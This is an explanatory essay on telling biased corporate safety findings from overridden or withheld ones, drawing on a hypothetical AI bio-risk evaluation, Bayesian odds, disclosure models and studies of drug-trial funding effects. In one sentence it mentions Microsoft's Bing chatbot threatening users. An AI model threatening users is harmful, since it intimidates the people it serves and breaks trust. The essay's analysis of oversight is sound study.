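# How to tell biased safety findings from overridden ones

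## Two ways safety research can fail inside a company

Companies that make risky products usually study the risks themselves. Drug makers run clinical trials, car makers crash-test their cars, and AI companies test new models before release for abilities such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The public relies heavily on this research because the company has the product, the data and the staff long before outsiders do.

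Safety research inside a company can fail to protect the public in two ways. The company's interests can bias the findings, so that the product looks safer than it is. Or managers can receive sound findings and act against them. The two failures can look identical from outside, and critics often call both "industry influence", but they require different evidence to prove and different measures to fix.

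### One launch, two histories

A hypothetical AI company is about to release a model and wants to know whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

In one version of the story, the safety team has two weeks to test the model. It gives the model four hundred multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology. The model declines to answer a third of them because the company has trained it to refuse such topics, and the team's scoring script counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The model scores below a biology graduate. The team concludes that the model offers little help, the managers believe the team, and the launch goes ahead. In fact, anyone who persuades the model to answer gets a great deal of help.

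In the other version, the team has three months. It recruits sixty volunteers with no biology training, gives half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and asks each to plan a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Nine of the thirty volunteers with the model produce a plan that an expert grades as workable, compared with one of the thirty with the search engine. The team writes a memo that recommends delaying the launch. The head of product reads it but launches anyway on Wednesday, knowing that a competitor will launch on Thursday.

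In both cases, the company states in its system card (the safety report that AI companies publish with a new model) that the model does not materially raise the risk of biological misuse. The people who wrote that statement believe it after the weak test, but some of them know better after the ignored memo. A reader can't tell from the card which failure occurred, because the launch and the reassurance are about equally likely in both cases. An outsider needs a signature, meaning something observable that is more likely under one failure than under the other (the ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio).

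A *finding* is a result about a product's safety together with the conclusion the researchers draw from it. It is a *biased finding* if the interests of whoever funds or employs the researchers have moved it away from what the evidence supports. The weak test produced a biased finding if those interests explain the weakness, for example by leading to the two-week deadline or to a general lack of curiosity about a script that gave a welcome answer. An *overridden finding* is a sound one that reached the people who decide, who then acted against it without a recorded reason to doubt it.

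A *withheld finding* is a sound one that the company keeps from the public, whatever it decided to do about it. The research is good, as in an override, but outsiders see a record more favorable than the evidence, as they do with bias. The company with the ignored memo both overrode its finding and withheld it, but a company can do one without the other. A company that discovers a danger, fixes the model before release and never tells anyone has withheld the finding without overriding it. If it instead publishes the alarming result in its system card and launches anyway, in breach of its own rules, it has overridden the finding openly.

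### Where each failure enters

A finding passes through seven stages on its way from an idea to a public claim, and something different can go wrong at each.

| Stage | What could go wrong in the biology case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Nobody asks what the model does once a user gets past the refusals | Bias |
| Method | The team picks a quick quiz over a trial with volunteers | Bias |
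| Result | The script counts refusals as wrong answers | Bias |
| Conclusion | The team writes "little help" where the scores support only "unclear" | Bias |
| Internal report | A middle manager trims the memo to one soothing line | Bias, as far as the decider is concerned |
| Decision | The head of product reads the full memo and launches | Override |
| Public statement | The system card leaves out the volunteer trial | Withholding |

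Influence over the choice of question is hard to spot because every study that follows can be honest. It also leaves the company with no findings to override on the questions it never studies. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives an example of this influence from the sugar industry. Internal documents from 1959 to 1971 revealed that the industry had funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar. In AI, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research tends to focus more on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as biased outputs.

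A company's researchers can bias findings through their choice of statistical methods. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical thresholds that Meta's researchers and their collaborators used for benefits and harms. The usual threshold is a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if no real effect exists. Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1 when they measured benefits to well-being. Collaborative studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election corrected for the number of comparisons made, which is stricter. In one of them, withdrawal from the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the study deemed the effect not significant. Correcting for multiple comparisons is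 good practice, so that study seems reasonable on its own. The problem appears only when the studies are compared, because even the corrected p-value falls below the 0.1 threshold used for benefits.

The choice of what to measure can bias a finding in a similar way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Twitter study of fact-checking notes that users attach to misleading posts. The study measured how far engagement fell after a note went up and found a real drop. But most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared, so measuring total sharing would have shown a much smaller effect.

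The typical fault at the conclusion stage is *spin*, a conclusion more favourable than the paper's own results support. It is the easiest kind of bias to catch because readers can compare the conclusion with the results.

Failures at the internal report stage are hard to classify. If a middle manager softens the memo, the researchers did their job and the head of product never saw a sound finding, so neither is an obvious culprit. Counting this as bias makes the most sense, because the company's interests changed the conclusion before it reached anyone who could act on it. The drawback is that a chief executive who makes clear that bad news is unwelcome may never technically override a finding.

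### A test for an override

An override is a serious thing to allege, and a launch followed by harm does not establish one. Four things have to hold together:

1. A specific finding existed before the decision. General unease among the staff does not count.
2. The finding reached the person who decided, with its conclusion intact.
3. The company's own rules, or its own advisers, pointed the other way.
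4. Nobody recorded a counter-analysis beforehand: a reason to doubt the finding or, where the rules leave room for judgement, a reason why the risk was worth bearing.

The third condition is easiest to check where a company has a safety framework, a set of written rules on which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, that its model Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that meets this threshold. If OpenAI had released Astra without them, there would have been little dispute about the third condition.

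Two weeks earlier, however, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising that framework as Astra neared the threshold (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models). Any decision should be judged by the version in force that day, so an outsider needs dated copies. Any company could also loosen a rule a week before a launch and still comply with it, which is why the condition includes advisers as well as rules.

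The fourth condition has a precedent in government. The National Academies' *Recommendations*, the closing part of a 1983 study of how US agencies assess health hazards, asked agencies to write down their assessment of a risk before deciding whether to regulate it, and to have an independent panel review the assessment. The panel's criticism would not bind the agency, but when the agency proposed to act, it would have to discuss any important criticism in writing, where others could inspect its reasoning.

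This test favors companies that keep good records. A memo written only as cover would pass unless the test also requires, as it should, that the memo predate the decision and address the actual result. The test also counts against managers who had a decent reason but only gave it orally, which seems right because outsiders can't check a conversation.

### Innocent explanations

Each failure leaves much the same evidence as an innocent alternative. For bias, the alternative is honest error. For example, a tired engineer may have written a scoring script that counted refusals as wrong answers, and nobody noticed.

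US institutions that investigate misconduct in federally funded health research face this question regularly. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises them to find out whether the problem is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis. The same questions work for safety tests. A single error that makes a model look safer tells an outsider little, but five errors in that direction suggest bias, because carelessness alone should make a model look too dangerous about as often as too safe.

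The borrowed test is limited because the Office of Research Integrity deals with fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and a finding can be biased without any of these. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes how a company can support scientists whose topics and methods tend to favour it. The published record can then be skewed even if everyone involved is sincere. Such selection is one possible source of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than independent studies of the same question do. Because honest researchers can still produce a biased finding, it is more useful to ask whether the company would have caught the same mistake if it had pointed the other way, since somebody would surely have read the code had the script made the model look alarming.

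An apparent override may instead be a defensible decision to accept a known risk. The National Academies committee separated the assessment of a risk, which should describe the danger as accurately as possible, from its management, which weighs health against other consequences and involves value judgements. A manager who launches despite a worrying result may be managing the risk properly. Suppose the head of product had written that the volunteer trial was correct, that a new filter blocks nearly all such requests, that vaccine researchers need the model, and that the framework leaves the choice to her. Someone could disagree with all of these claims and still not call her decision an override. If the framework had forbidden release outright, her decision would be an override even if vaccine researchers needed the model.

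### Bias toward alarm

Interests can push safety findings toward alarm as well as reassurance. A safety team may want a bigger budget, a company may want its product to sound powerful, and a rival may pay for critical research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) describe a dispute over a rival's funding. Google questioned critical work by the Campaign for Accountability on the grounds that Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, funded it.

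There is also an old theory that established firms welcome strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in AI and found few. Only three of their 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that it applied.

Alarm matters for the four-part test because a finding must be sound to count as overridden. Managers may be right to set aside an inflated warning, even if the memo looks bad when it leaks.

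### The industry-capture critique

Much of the writing on corporate influence over AI research starts with the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that in 1954 cigarette companies privately accepted the studies linking smoking to lung cancer, but publicly ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers pledging to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. The companies also set up a research fund, whose administrators, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking is dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla see large technology companies using money in similar ways: to look responsible, influence universities, steer research questions and find friendly academics.

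The paper's own data show how many researchers had received that money. Among computer science faculty at four leading North American universities, 77 of the 149 whose funding could be determined had received awards or grants from a large technology company. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 had. These counts do not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and the paper does not claim that the companies intend to distort research. Litigation opened the tobacco companies' files, but nothing equivalent existed for technology firms.

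The comparison covers two different situations. The tobacco companies knew the truth and acted against it. The paper's most pointed example from technology is a leaked instruction for Google scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. That instruction puts pressure on the conclusions themselves, which could leave managers as misinformed as everyone else.

Wei and colleagues come closer to a useful division. They interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. In 10 of the 17 interviews, experts named academic capture, where industry money and computing resources shape what scholars study, as an important channel. In 9, they named information management, where companies withhold important facts about their systems or release only flattering ones. Academic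 capture mostly produces biased findings, while information management includes withholding sound ones. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and can't be used to estimate how often either problem occurs. The interviewers did not contact anyone then working at a developer of general-purpose AI, and most of the experts did not think that US policy was already captured.

Other papers don't clearly separate these categories. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list buried internal research and slanted study design together as mechanisms of industry influence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the evidence on AI is biased, but their opening example is Microsoft's failure to publish a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. That example concerns disclosure, and Microsoft's engineers may have understood the episode well. Birhane,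 Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sort 27 mechanisms of capture and separate influence over knowledge from influence over regulators. That division does not depend on whether a company believed its own research.

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) has the most detailed catalogue of how companies influence science, with 64 specific strategies drawn from 68 publications on eight industries. They include funding "safe" research, controlling study design and suppressing unfavourable results. None of the 64 is a company acting against its own sound finding. The omission is reasonable because the paper is about influence on science, and a manager who ignores a correct memo hasn't influenced the research behind it.

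Blurring the two kinds of failure does little harm when a critic only wants to know whether to trust a company's reassurance, but it matters once someone proposes a remedy. Better-funded independent academics, or a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its records), could have rerun the biology quiz and discovered the faulty script. Rerunning the volunteer trial would only have confirmed a result that the head of product already had.

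## What theory predicts each failure would leave behind

An outsider trying to tell a biased finding from an overridden one usually has only a few clues, such as a leaked memo, a resignation or a test that somebody else repeated. Probability theory gives a rule for combining these clues. Philosophers and economists have built models of how interested parties distort or hide evidence, and the outsider can use these models to work out which clues to expect.

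### Adding up the clues

The rule is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Here a clue's likelihood ratio is its probability under override divided by its probability under bias. A ratio above 1 favors override, a ratio below 1 favors bias, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

Suppose a company reassured the public about a product that turned out to be dangerous, and an outsider considers override and bias equally likely, so the odds start at 1 to 1. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

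| Clue | Probability under override | Probability under bias | Multiplies the odds of override by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo of private alarm leaks | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| No such memo leaks | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Outsiders confirm the internal results | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Outsiders fail to confirm them | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

A leaked memo raises the odds of override to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. The absence of a leaked memo lowers the probability only to 42%, because most overrides in this example don't produce a leak either. The absence of a memo is stronger evidence when people have looked harder for one. If a court had opened the company's files, the chance of finding a memo might be 0.9 under override and 0.15 under bias. Finding none would then cut the probability of override to about 11%.

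If no memo leaks but outsiders confirm the internal results, even starting odds become 0.74 × 2.7, or nearly 2 to 1, which gives about a 66% probability of override. So an outsider with no incriminating document may still have reason to lean toward override. Someone who began at 3 to 1 against override, however, would end at only 40%. The calculation also leaves out every other explanation, including a manager who had a good reason to accept the risk.

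To tell the two failures apart, outsiders have to compare their own results with the company's internal results, which they may not have. Showing only that a public reassurance is false does little to help. In the biology example, a new volunteer trial would contradict the system card whether the company's internal finding was biased or overridden.

Multiplying ratios works only if each clue adds something new. Suppose the memo's author resigns over the memo. Because both clues come from the same event, the ratio for the resignation should compare how likely the author was to resign, given that the memo existed, under override and under bias. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the ratio is only about 1.3, and the odds of override rise from 6 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. Counting the resignation as a second sign of private alarm, with its own ratio of 6, would instead give odds of 36 to 1,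 or 97%, shrinking the remaining doubt from 11% to less than 3%.

### Honest researchers and a biased field

The invented value of 0.3 for confirmation under bias is based on the assumption that a biased finding usually fails to replicate. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a kind of bias that would persist when the work is repeated.

Their case is a class of heart drugs. Many cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would save lives, because these heartbeats precede most heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard tested this by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and cost far less. Drug companies sought out Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also convened a conference on how the US Food and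 Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there argued that measuring the prevention of cardiac death was "unreasonably expensive". After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989, a randomized trial that counted deaths reported that the drugs dramatically increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Holman and Bruner conclude there was "no whistle to be blown". Morganroth had held the same views before he took industry money, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

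They argue that three conditions are enough to produce this outcome: researchers who use different methods, a profession that rewards productivity, and a company that can choose whom to fund. They checked the argument with a simulation:

1. Twenty researchers repeatedly choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding is better, with an average success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug.
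2. Each researcher's method has its own slant, so some methods make the drug look better than it is.
3. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and their neighbors'. Money never changes how they reason.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone already there, most likely someone productive.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look better than its true average by more than a set margin.

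Industry-funded researchers produce more data and train more successors, so their methods spread. Even modest industry funding made the research community significantly less likely to settle on the better option. A public funder that backed the most productive researchers made things worse, because company money had helped make them productive. Public funding helped only if the funder ignored the work industry had paid for.

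The simulated company knows the slant of every method in advance, which no real funder could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, changed the model so that the company has to learn from each round of results. The company could still push the field toward the wrong answer, although funding researchers at random seemed to counteract this. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that rules on market access also limit this kind of influence by narrowing the range of methods, but a company that chooses its own safety tests faces no such limit.

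These simulations show that selection can bias a field, not how often it does, but they still affect how much an outsider should learn from a successful re-test. A second laboratory that counted irregular heartbeats would probably have confirmed the first one's results, because both would have used the same misleading measure. Only a re-test with a different method, such as counting deaths, could have exposed the problem. If confirmation has a probability of 0.8 under both bias and override, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't help distinguish them. The outsider who found no memo should then leave the probability of override at 42% rather than raise it to 66%.

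### True results that mislead

A company can also mislead people without influencing any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this using the tobacco industry's tactics. Scientists in the model compare a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policymakers run no tests of their own, start out skeptical of the new option, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those in which the new option did badly.

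Every result the policymakers receive is real, but under many settings they become almost certain of the wrong conclusion while the scientists become almost certain of the right one.

The propagandist relies on studies that mislead by chance. If the new option works 55% of the time, the paper's formula implies that about 26% of studies with ten trials will show it working less than half the time. That falls to about 13% with 100 trials per study and below 0.1% with 1,000. The propagandist therefore does best when studies are small, the true difference is slight and policymakers consult few scientists. Adding more scientists doesn't reliably help, because if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, they see more misleading results from the propagandist.

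In another version, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. A propagandist who can fund 1,000 trials does best by running 1,000 one-trial studies and reporting the failures. But sharing other people's results often works better, and it costs less and is less likely to be exposed.

Double counting also contributes. A policymaker may hear about a study from both the scientist who ran it and the propagandist, and update on it each time. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this repetition, the propagandist had less influence, particularly on policymakers who consulted many scientists.

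The model applies equally well if the policymaker is a chief executive and the propagandist is a middle manager who forwards only the reassuring test results. Whether the selection misleads the executive or only the public, the files should contain more studies than the audience saw. A hand-picked result should also be hard to repeat. With ten trials and a 55% success rate, a new study would mislead in the same direction only about a quarter of the time.

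### When silence is bad news

Outsiders often have to interpret a missing result, such as a system card with nothing about biological weapons. Economists study this problem with disclosure games, in which a seller knows something about a product and decides what to reveal. In Milgrom's version (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981), a salesman can hide facts but can't lie about them.

Suppose a product's safety score can be any whole number from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 reveals it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 gains by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down the scale, until only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain. Buyers can therefore assume that a silent seller has a 1, and any seller with a higher score does best to reveal it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

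Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst fact reported. Similarly, if an AI company publishes twelve test results out of a possible forty, a skeptical reader would assume that the other twenty-eight are no better than the worst of the twelve.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to hide. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who may have no private information, which makes their silence ambiguous. Duke University's lecture notes *Disclosure models* (2025) add that silence is also ambiguous when disclosure is costly, since a manager's news may be good but not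 good enough to justify the expense. Inconclusive tests can have the same effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows that a product is poor stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish this from a test that settled nothing.

A company's silence can suggest that its product is dangerous even if most silent companies aren't hiding a result. Suppose half of 100 companies have dangerous products, and 60 of the 100 run a reliable test. Thirty get a good result and publish it, while thirty get a bad one and keep quiet. The other 40 never test, so they have nothing to publish, and 20 of them have dangerous products. Of the 70 silent companies, 50 (71%) therefore have a dangerous product, compared with 50% of all companies. Only 30 of the 70 (43%) are hiding a result.

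If a company in this example publishes no score, that is a decent warning about its product, but it doesn't reliably show what the company knew. Requiring every company to publish a list of the tests it had run, even without the results, would fix this, because the thirty companies with bad results would each have a test listed with no score beside it.

### The test nobody runs

A company can also avoid bad news by never looking for it. Milgrom (2008) asks in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* whether sellers will test too little when testing and reporting are costly. Knowing the result may cost a company much more than running the test.

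Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a danger. A good result would bring in an extra $10 million in sales. A bad one would cost $40 million, either because the company delays the launch or because it launches with a damaging memo on file. The expected gain is $7 million and the expected cost is $13 million, so the company does better not to test. (These numbers are invented too.)

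If the company could bury a bad result for free, testing would have an expected profit of $6 million. Strategic ignorance therefore pays only when knowledge is dangerous to the company, for example because courts can open its files, staff might leak, or its safety framework forces it to act on a bad score. The same conditions make overrides easier to prove. A strict rule requiring a company to act on bad results can discourage it from testing, unless skipping the test also costs it money. The company in this example would test if customers' reaction to an untested product cost it $15 million.

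Under strategic ignorance, nobody can prove an override either, because there is no finding to override, unless the company refused a test after a smaller study had already found signs of danger. In that case, managers may have overridden the smaller study.

The best clue would be a request for a test that managers turned down, though even this can be hard to interpret. The heart-drug companies had an obvious interest in avoiding trials that counted deaths, but such trials took years and cost far more, so an honest manager could also have turned them down because of the budget.

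### Sincere staff in an irresponsible company

The blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* explains why the sincerity of a company's employees, which people often cite in its defense, is weak evidence. It describes an AI company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so the company should take the gamble. Its employees would object if they knew the odds, but people's estimates of the risk vary. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough, the whole staff will sincerely support the gamble.

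Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so they are right on average. If only people with estimates below 5% end up at the company, the average estimate inside is 2.5%, a quarter of the true risk, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because people can decide for themselves whether to join or stay. A commenter on the post who writes as an OpenAI employee calls selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave because of stress. The commenter also says that OpenAI doesn't really fire people for caring about extinction risk, and doubts that keeping teams apart explains much. This is one insider's guess, and the post lists its mechanisms only to show that they are possible.

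The post also describes how a company can keep worried employees quiet. If it replaces anyone who objects with someone who will comply, objecting achieves nothing unless others join in. Each employee then has a reason to stay silent, even if all of them are alarmed. Selective hiring, which biases findings, and this pressure, which makes overrides easier, can both result in a workforce that never complains in public. Employees would still express worry in private messages if the company had silenced its critics, but not if it had hired optimists.

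Another commenter suggests that employees may consider the work risky but believe that a less responsible company would take over if theirs failed. If managers write this down before a launch, it might count as a recorded reason for accepting the risk, in which case the launch would not be an override. An outsider would then have to judge whether the reason addressed the finding or could have excused any launch.

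### What to look for

Each mechanism suggests different things to look for in documents, dissent and re-tests:

| Mechanism | Internal documents | Dissent | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Written alarm that reached the decider before the launch | From people who know the result, perhaps only in private | Matches the internal result |
| Funding of convenient methods | Decisions about whom to fund, with little sign of alarm | From researchers outside the favored group, about methods | Agrees if the method is the same, disagrees if a better one is used |
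| Selective sharing | More studies than the audience saw | From people who have seen the full set | Often fails to repeat the chosen studies |
| Strategic ignorance | Refused or postponed requests for tests | From staff who wanted the test | Outsiders find the danger first, with no internal result to compare |
| Selective hiring | Private messages as calm as the public statements | Mostly from people who left or never joined | May match the measurements without settling what they imply |

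The content of a complaint matters more than the number of people who make it. Two employees may resign on the same day, and newspapers may report a single revolt, but the one who says "we measured this and they launched anyway" is describing an override, while the one who says "we never measured this properly" is describing bias.

Some histories leave identical evidence. Suppose a researcher notices that the biology quiz counted refusals as wrong answers, repeats the test correctly without saving the results, and tells the head of product in person. The head of product launches anyway. At another company, nobody notices the mistake. Both companies' files contain the same flawed quiz, and re-tests reveal the same danger. Every clue is equally likely under either history, a ratio of 1, so collecting more of them doesn't change an outsider's starting odds. Only the researcher or the head of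 product could reveal which company had the conversation.

If one company deliberately avoids a test without recording why, and another never thinks of the test, outsiders will find the same gap in both companies' records. They can establish that the research was inadequate, but not that the company's interests were the reason.

Selective hiring is hardest to detect when nobody can measure the risk directly. If a company's staff put the chance of catastrophe from a launch at 2.5% and outside critics put it at 10%, then a launch without a catastrophe had a probability of 97.5% by the staff's estimate and 90% by the critics'. The ratio of those probabilities is only 1.08, so the uneventful launch is barely any evidence of whether the company hired people with good judgment or people who happened to be optimists.

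## Statistical comparisons of company-funded and independent studies

Someone who can't see a company's files can still look for a funding effect by comparing published company-funded studies with independent ones. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the mid-1990s and have learned a good deal about what they can and can't conclude from them.

### Measuring a funding effect

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers usually gather the clinical trials of one class of drugs or one area of treatment, sort them by declared funding source, and compare the outcomes. This method suits medicine because most trial reports list their funders and many trials address nearly the same question.

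Researchers often express the comparison as a *risk ratio*, the share of sponsored studies that favor the product divided by the share of independent studies that do. For example, if 76 of 100 sponsored studies and 60 of 100 independent ones favored a product, the risk ratio would be 76 ÷ 60, or about 1.27. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Researchers report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

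The main evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (Cochrane is an organization that reviews medical research). They pooled 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices:

| Outcome compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
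| Results on how well the product works favor it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

The ratio for agreement measures spin. If a sponsor's influence ended once the results were in, conclusions would match results equally often in sponsored and independent papers, and the ratio would be 1. The actual ratio was 0.83, which means that agreement was about 17% less common in sponsored papers. For example, if the conclusions matched the results in 90 of 100 independent papers, they would match in only about 75 of 100 sponsored ones.

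Spin can't explain the ratio of 1.27 for results, because that comparison doesn't include what the authors wrote about their numbers. The cause came earlier, in the choice of question, the method or the selection of results to publish. Since the ratio for conclusions is only slightly higher, most of the funding effect seems to exist before anyone writes a conclusion. That inference is rough, because the two ratios come from different sets of papers and their intervals overlap. The agreement ratio is also uncertain, because it is based on only six papers, and it doesn't show the direction of the mismatches.

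The ratio for harms matters most for safety research, but it is the weakest of the four. Its confidence interval ranges from sponsored studies being about a third less likely than independent ones to report favorable results on harms to almost three times as likely. Cochrane rates this evidence as very low quality. Anyone who cites the review to show that companies understate the dangers of their products is therefore relying on a result about how well the products work.

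### Good technique and favorable answers

Lundh and colleagues compared sponsored and independent trials on standard measures of quality. They found no difference in how well the trials assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or reported outcomes. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The researchers concluded that the usual quality checklists can't explain the bias.

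Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers thought sponsors could influence results, starting with how they frame the question. For example, a trial can have perfect blinding and still compare a new drug with too small a dose of the old one. An AI company could likewise run a careful, well-documented test of the wrong ability, and a reader who checked only the test's technique would approve of it.

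*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 heavily cited trials with industry sponsorship. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone (279 of 303) and 80% of those with mixed funding (85 of 106). The paper reports this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the risk ratio is only about 1.15, because odds ratios grow much faster than risk ratios when most results are favorable. All of these trials had some industry funding, so they don't offer a comparison with independent work.

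Some studies find no funding effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical research, counts 11 earlier studies, of which five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. These results are a decent reason to doubt that the effect is equally strong everywhere.

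Other null results are weak evidence against a funding effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of bacteria and fibers added to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials had positive conclusions (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). The ratio of 1.26 is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for results. The review had too few independent trials to distinguish such a difference from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 76% and 60% requires roughly 130 studies in each group.

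### The same trials in two versions

Cochrane's reviewers had to compare different trials, whereas *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared two accounts of the same trials, which rules out many other explanations for a difference.

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They have to state in advance how they will collect and analyze the data, and later submit the results of that analysis along with the raw data. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched medical journals for each trial and, if they couldn't find it, contacted the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

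| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The journals reported 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. Trials missing from the journals and altered accounts of published trials contributed about equally to the gap. If the journals had published the same 51 trials but reported them as the FDA judged them, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The 11 altered accounts raised that to 94%.

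In each of those 11 trials, the drug did not significantly outperform the placebo on the main outcome that the company had chosen in advance. The journal article instead highlighted a different, positive result as if it had been the main one. Two articles still mentioned the original outcome, and nine left it out.

The conclusions of those nine articles may agree perfectly with their printed results because the articles omit the disappointing result. Measuring spin by the agreement ratio in the Cochrane review can therefore miss some of the worst distortions, which readers can spot only with the original plan.

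The selective reporting also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an *effect size*, which here is the difference between the average outcomes with the drug and the placebo, divided by how much patients' outcomes vary. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Each of the 12 drugs had a larger effect size in the journals.

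Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. A preference among editors for exciting results would explain the missing trials more easily than the switched outcomes. Either way, the companies had the original results, because they had sent them to the FDA. The 22 unpublished negative or questionable trials look more like withheld findings than biased ones, since the FDA saw results that doctors reading the journals did not. The 11 altered articles gave doctors a biased version of the findings, although the FDA had a sound version on file.

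The problem seems to have become smaller. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same paper's count. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In the time between the two groups of drugs, journals and US law introduced new requirements to register trials and report results, which may have helped.

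The published record for vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, was still very misleading. Journals had published two trials, both positive, but the FDA had records of five more, all negative. Three of those five tested only lower doses than the published trials, which might explain why they failed but doesn't justify leaving them unpublished.

All these figures concern how well antidepressants work. They show that a regulator's file can expose selective reporting, but they don't measure how often companies report safety results selectively.

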